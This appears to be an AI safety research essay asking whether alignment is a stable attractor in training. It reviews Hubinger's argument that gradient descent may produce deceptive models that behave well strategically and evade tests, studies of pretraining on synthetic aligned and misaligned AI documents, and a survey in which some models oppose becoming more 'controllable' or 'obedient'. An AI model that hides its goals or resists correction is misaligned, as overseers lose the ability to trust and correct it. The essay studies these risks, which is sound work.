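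Once the model understands its training, gradient descent can use that understanding in two ways. It can replace the stand-ins with a pointer to whatever the developers want, but aiming the pointer exactly takes many small corrections. Or it can turn a stand-in into a long-term goal, which immediately gives the model a reason to do whatever scores well. According to Hubinger, all three end points are stable, and the deceptive one is the easiest to reach.

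Under low path dependence, every training run arrives at the same kind of solution, whichever one training favours overall. A preference for simple solutions would favour deception, because a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, while an aligned one must encode the intended goal. A preference for fast computation would work against deception, because a deceptive model must keep working out that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, so he expects deception under low path dependence as well as high.

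The argument assumes training so demanding that only models with a full understanding of the goal do well, and it treats goals as neat, separate components. Hubinger says real models will be messier. Clymer and colleagues add that the misalignment observed so far looks mostly like characters from the pretraining data or behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded, rather than goals that a model stumbled on and then hid.

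Even if the argument for it holds, the deceptive end point is only partly stable. Once the model behaves well for strategic reasons, training maintains that behaviour, but the model's score no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so no gradient acts on the goal except from regularisation.

The table shows what a study with many seeds would find in each case.

| Case | Ordinary tests during training | A convincing chance to misbehave unobserved |
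|---|---|---|
| High path dependence | All seeds pass | Some seeds pass and others fail |
| Low path dependence, training favours alignment | All seeds pass | All seeds pass |
| Low path dependence, training favours deception | All seeds pass | All seeds fail |

All three cases predict that seeds will agree on ordinary tests, so that agreement is not reassuring. Agreement on the harder test would be informative only if the models believed they had a real opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects such tests to catch some early deceptive models, but to stop working as models get better at recognising them. Retraining a caught model might only make it more cautious.

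If some models passed the harder test and others failed, that would in one respect be better than unanimous passes that nobody can interpret. It would prove that the recipe can produce both kinds of model, and would let researchers compare the internals of each.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) breaks path dependence into eight properties that researchers could test separately. These properties include how much runs differ between seeds, whether the differences form distinct clusters, and whether the clusters are stable. If the clusters are stable, a pulse experiment, which nudges the weights, should show what Hebbar and Hubinger call a "bimodal effect", in which each nudge either fades or persists.

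Hebbar and Hubinger also separate two kinds of consistency: how well the middle of a run predicts its end, and how well one run predicts another. Placing training on a single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that when one kind is strong the other is weak, which they leave open. Some post-training results don't fit that scale. In the most extreme of Feng and colleagues' tests, the rate of admitting failure showed neither kind of consistency, while the pattern of refusals in the 150 safety-trained models hardly depended on the post-training seed.

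Path dependence thus seems to vary between behaviours, even within post-training. For a behaviour with high path dependence, a check halfway through a run would be more useful, but one laboratory's good result would be weaker evidence that another laboratory would get the same.

### Starting from a more aligned model

If aligned behaviour had a basin in ordinary post-training, models that start inside it should end up aligned and models that start outside should not. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Alignment Pretraining*, because they changed the starting point and kept the post-training fixed.

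They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI does the right thing in one model's documents and the wrong thing in the other's. Each test question presents a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

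| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions that match the synthetic documents | Questions from a textbook, with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and training on preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with added aligned text chose it 9% of the time. The gap on the matching questions had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25.

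We would expect the gap to shrink but persist if the models were nearing two different attractors, but also if they were slowly approaching a single one. If each repeat of the same post-training shrank the gap by the same factor, five more repeats would bring it below five points. Two measurements can't show whether the gap is levelling off or still closing.

A third possibility, which the post-training data make plausible, is that the landscape is flat. The safety examples dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test covers deception, power-seeking and loss of control, so training may have had little effect on the measured behaviour. In several settings, the model with added aligned text became slightly more misaligned during post-training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to this mismatch between the examples and the test. If aligned behaviour had a basin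 of attraction, the model should have become less misaligned.

The model with added misaligned text started with a higher misalignment score than the one with ordinary text, 51% against 45%, but ended with a lower one. If the score captured everything relevant about the starting point, the two models should have behaved alike once their scores met, so the first could not have overtaken the second. Either the score leaves out something important or chance played a part. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it.

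Chance is hard to rule out because each condition had only one run. The error bars measure variation across prompt wordings, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different seed.

An early draft had stronger evidence of a restoring force. Further fine-tuning on harmless multiple-choice and coding questions seemed to return each model towards its level of alignment before post-training, so that models that had started out well aligned became more aligned and the others lost what they had gained. The researchers withdrew this finding after repeating the test with about a hundred times as much data. The published version reports that the effects of pretraining persist through such fine-tuning, which again is not evidence of a restoring force. It also reports that starting out better aligned did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so if there is a basin, fine-tuning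 on narrowly harmful examples is enough to take a model out of it.

A proper test need not take much more compute. Adding the synthetic documents only in the last billion tokens of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout: after post-training, the models made 15.2% misaligned choices with late addition and 13.2% with addition throughout. If each token takes as much compute as in pretraining, that last stage and the supervised fine-tuning would together take about 180 GPU hours. A hundred such runs would use roughly as much compute as pretraining one model, and could cover five starting points with 20 seeds each. Continuing post-training that targets the measured behaviour until the scores stop changing would show whether the five groups settle around one value or two.

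### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the synthetic documents on a model similar in size to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

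On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though closer together and all more aligned. The difference shrank as the tests became less like the documents. In most of the chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The copy trained on aligned documents did better in a test of whether a model would use blackmail, and the copy trained on misaligned ones did better in a test of concern for people's long-term interests. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

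Both copies trained on documents about AI did at least as well in every chat test as the copy trained without them. Training on any documents about alignment may therefore have helped, whether or not the AI in them behaved well. OpenAI also raises this possibility.

The scores in nearly all the chat tests also rose during reinforcement learning, although nothing in that training aimed at safety. Different starting points led to similar, fairly aligned results, which is roughly what a single attractor would produce. But midtraining may never have made behaviour in those tests very different, which would have left little room for convergence. With one run per condition, small differences in either direction could also be due to the seed.

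The much longer reasoning training and the broader tests are more likely reasons for the weaker effect than the amount of text. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, not far below the 500 million with which Tice and colleagues obtained most of their effect. Together, the two studies fit a shifted starting point better than a basin. The shift lasts where later training leaves the behaviour alone, and is hard to find where later training or the test moves further away.

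### Asking models about their own modification

The agent claim is harder to test, because it concerns what a system would do if it could influence its own successors. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from five companies, the leading ones as of late 2025, directly about 173 traits such as "honest", "deceptive" and "intelligent". Each model rated from 1 to 5 how much it would want developers to give it more of the trait, and how much it would want them to give it less. The author had scored every trait for how aligned it is, and calculated the correlation between these scores and the models' answers.

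| Model | Correlation with alignment | After allowing for how pleasant the word sounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.04 | −0.29 |

Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. But xAI's Grok models showed little preference for aligned traits in general, and none once the study controlled for pleasant-sounding words. The author reasons that a natural attractor would have drawn all the companies' models to similar answers, and concludes that alignment is something most developers aim for, not a state that models would reach by themselves.

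That conclusion is about training, and comparing companies is a poor way to test it because each company uses its own recipe. In the tilted double well, a strong enough push removes an attractor that would otherwise exist. One reader of the study similarly argued that xAI had deliberately trained Grok away from a friendly default, which suggests there was a pull to overcome. The author replied that the pull can't be very strong if one company escaped it. The reader agreed that it might be weak but thought the basin could still be wide.

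The need for a deliberate push is not good evidence of an attractor either. Pretraining data now contain many conversations with polite assistants, so a new model may start out friendly even if nothing keeps it that way. Agreement among all five companies would also have been weak evidence, since they train on similar text and aim at similar assistants.

The answers are mixed evidence for the agent claim itself. Most models favoured becoming more helpful, honest and ethical, but were lukewarm about or opposed to becoming more "controllable", "obedient" or "submissive". Christiano's argument depends on a system wanting its overseer to be able to correct it, which is closer to the second group of traits. However, a model could reject the word "submissive" and still favour having its faults repaired, which the questions didn't test.

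The larger problem is that a model's answers may not predict how it behaves. GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative and sycophantic, although critics faulted it for both. The answers also had no consequences, and developers train models to give answers that people approve of. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* proposes a better experiment, which is to fine-tune each model towards a trait and measure whether the trait is harder to instil in models that say they oppose it. If researchers then stopped this fine-tuning and resumed the original training, they would also learn whether the models return to their earlier behaviour.
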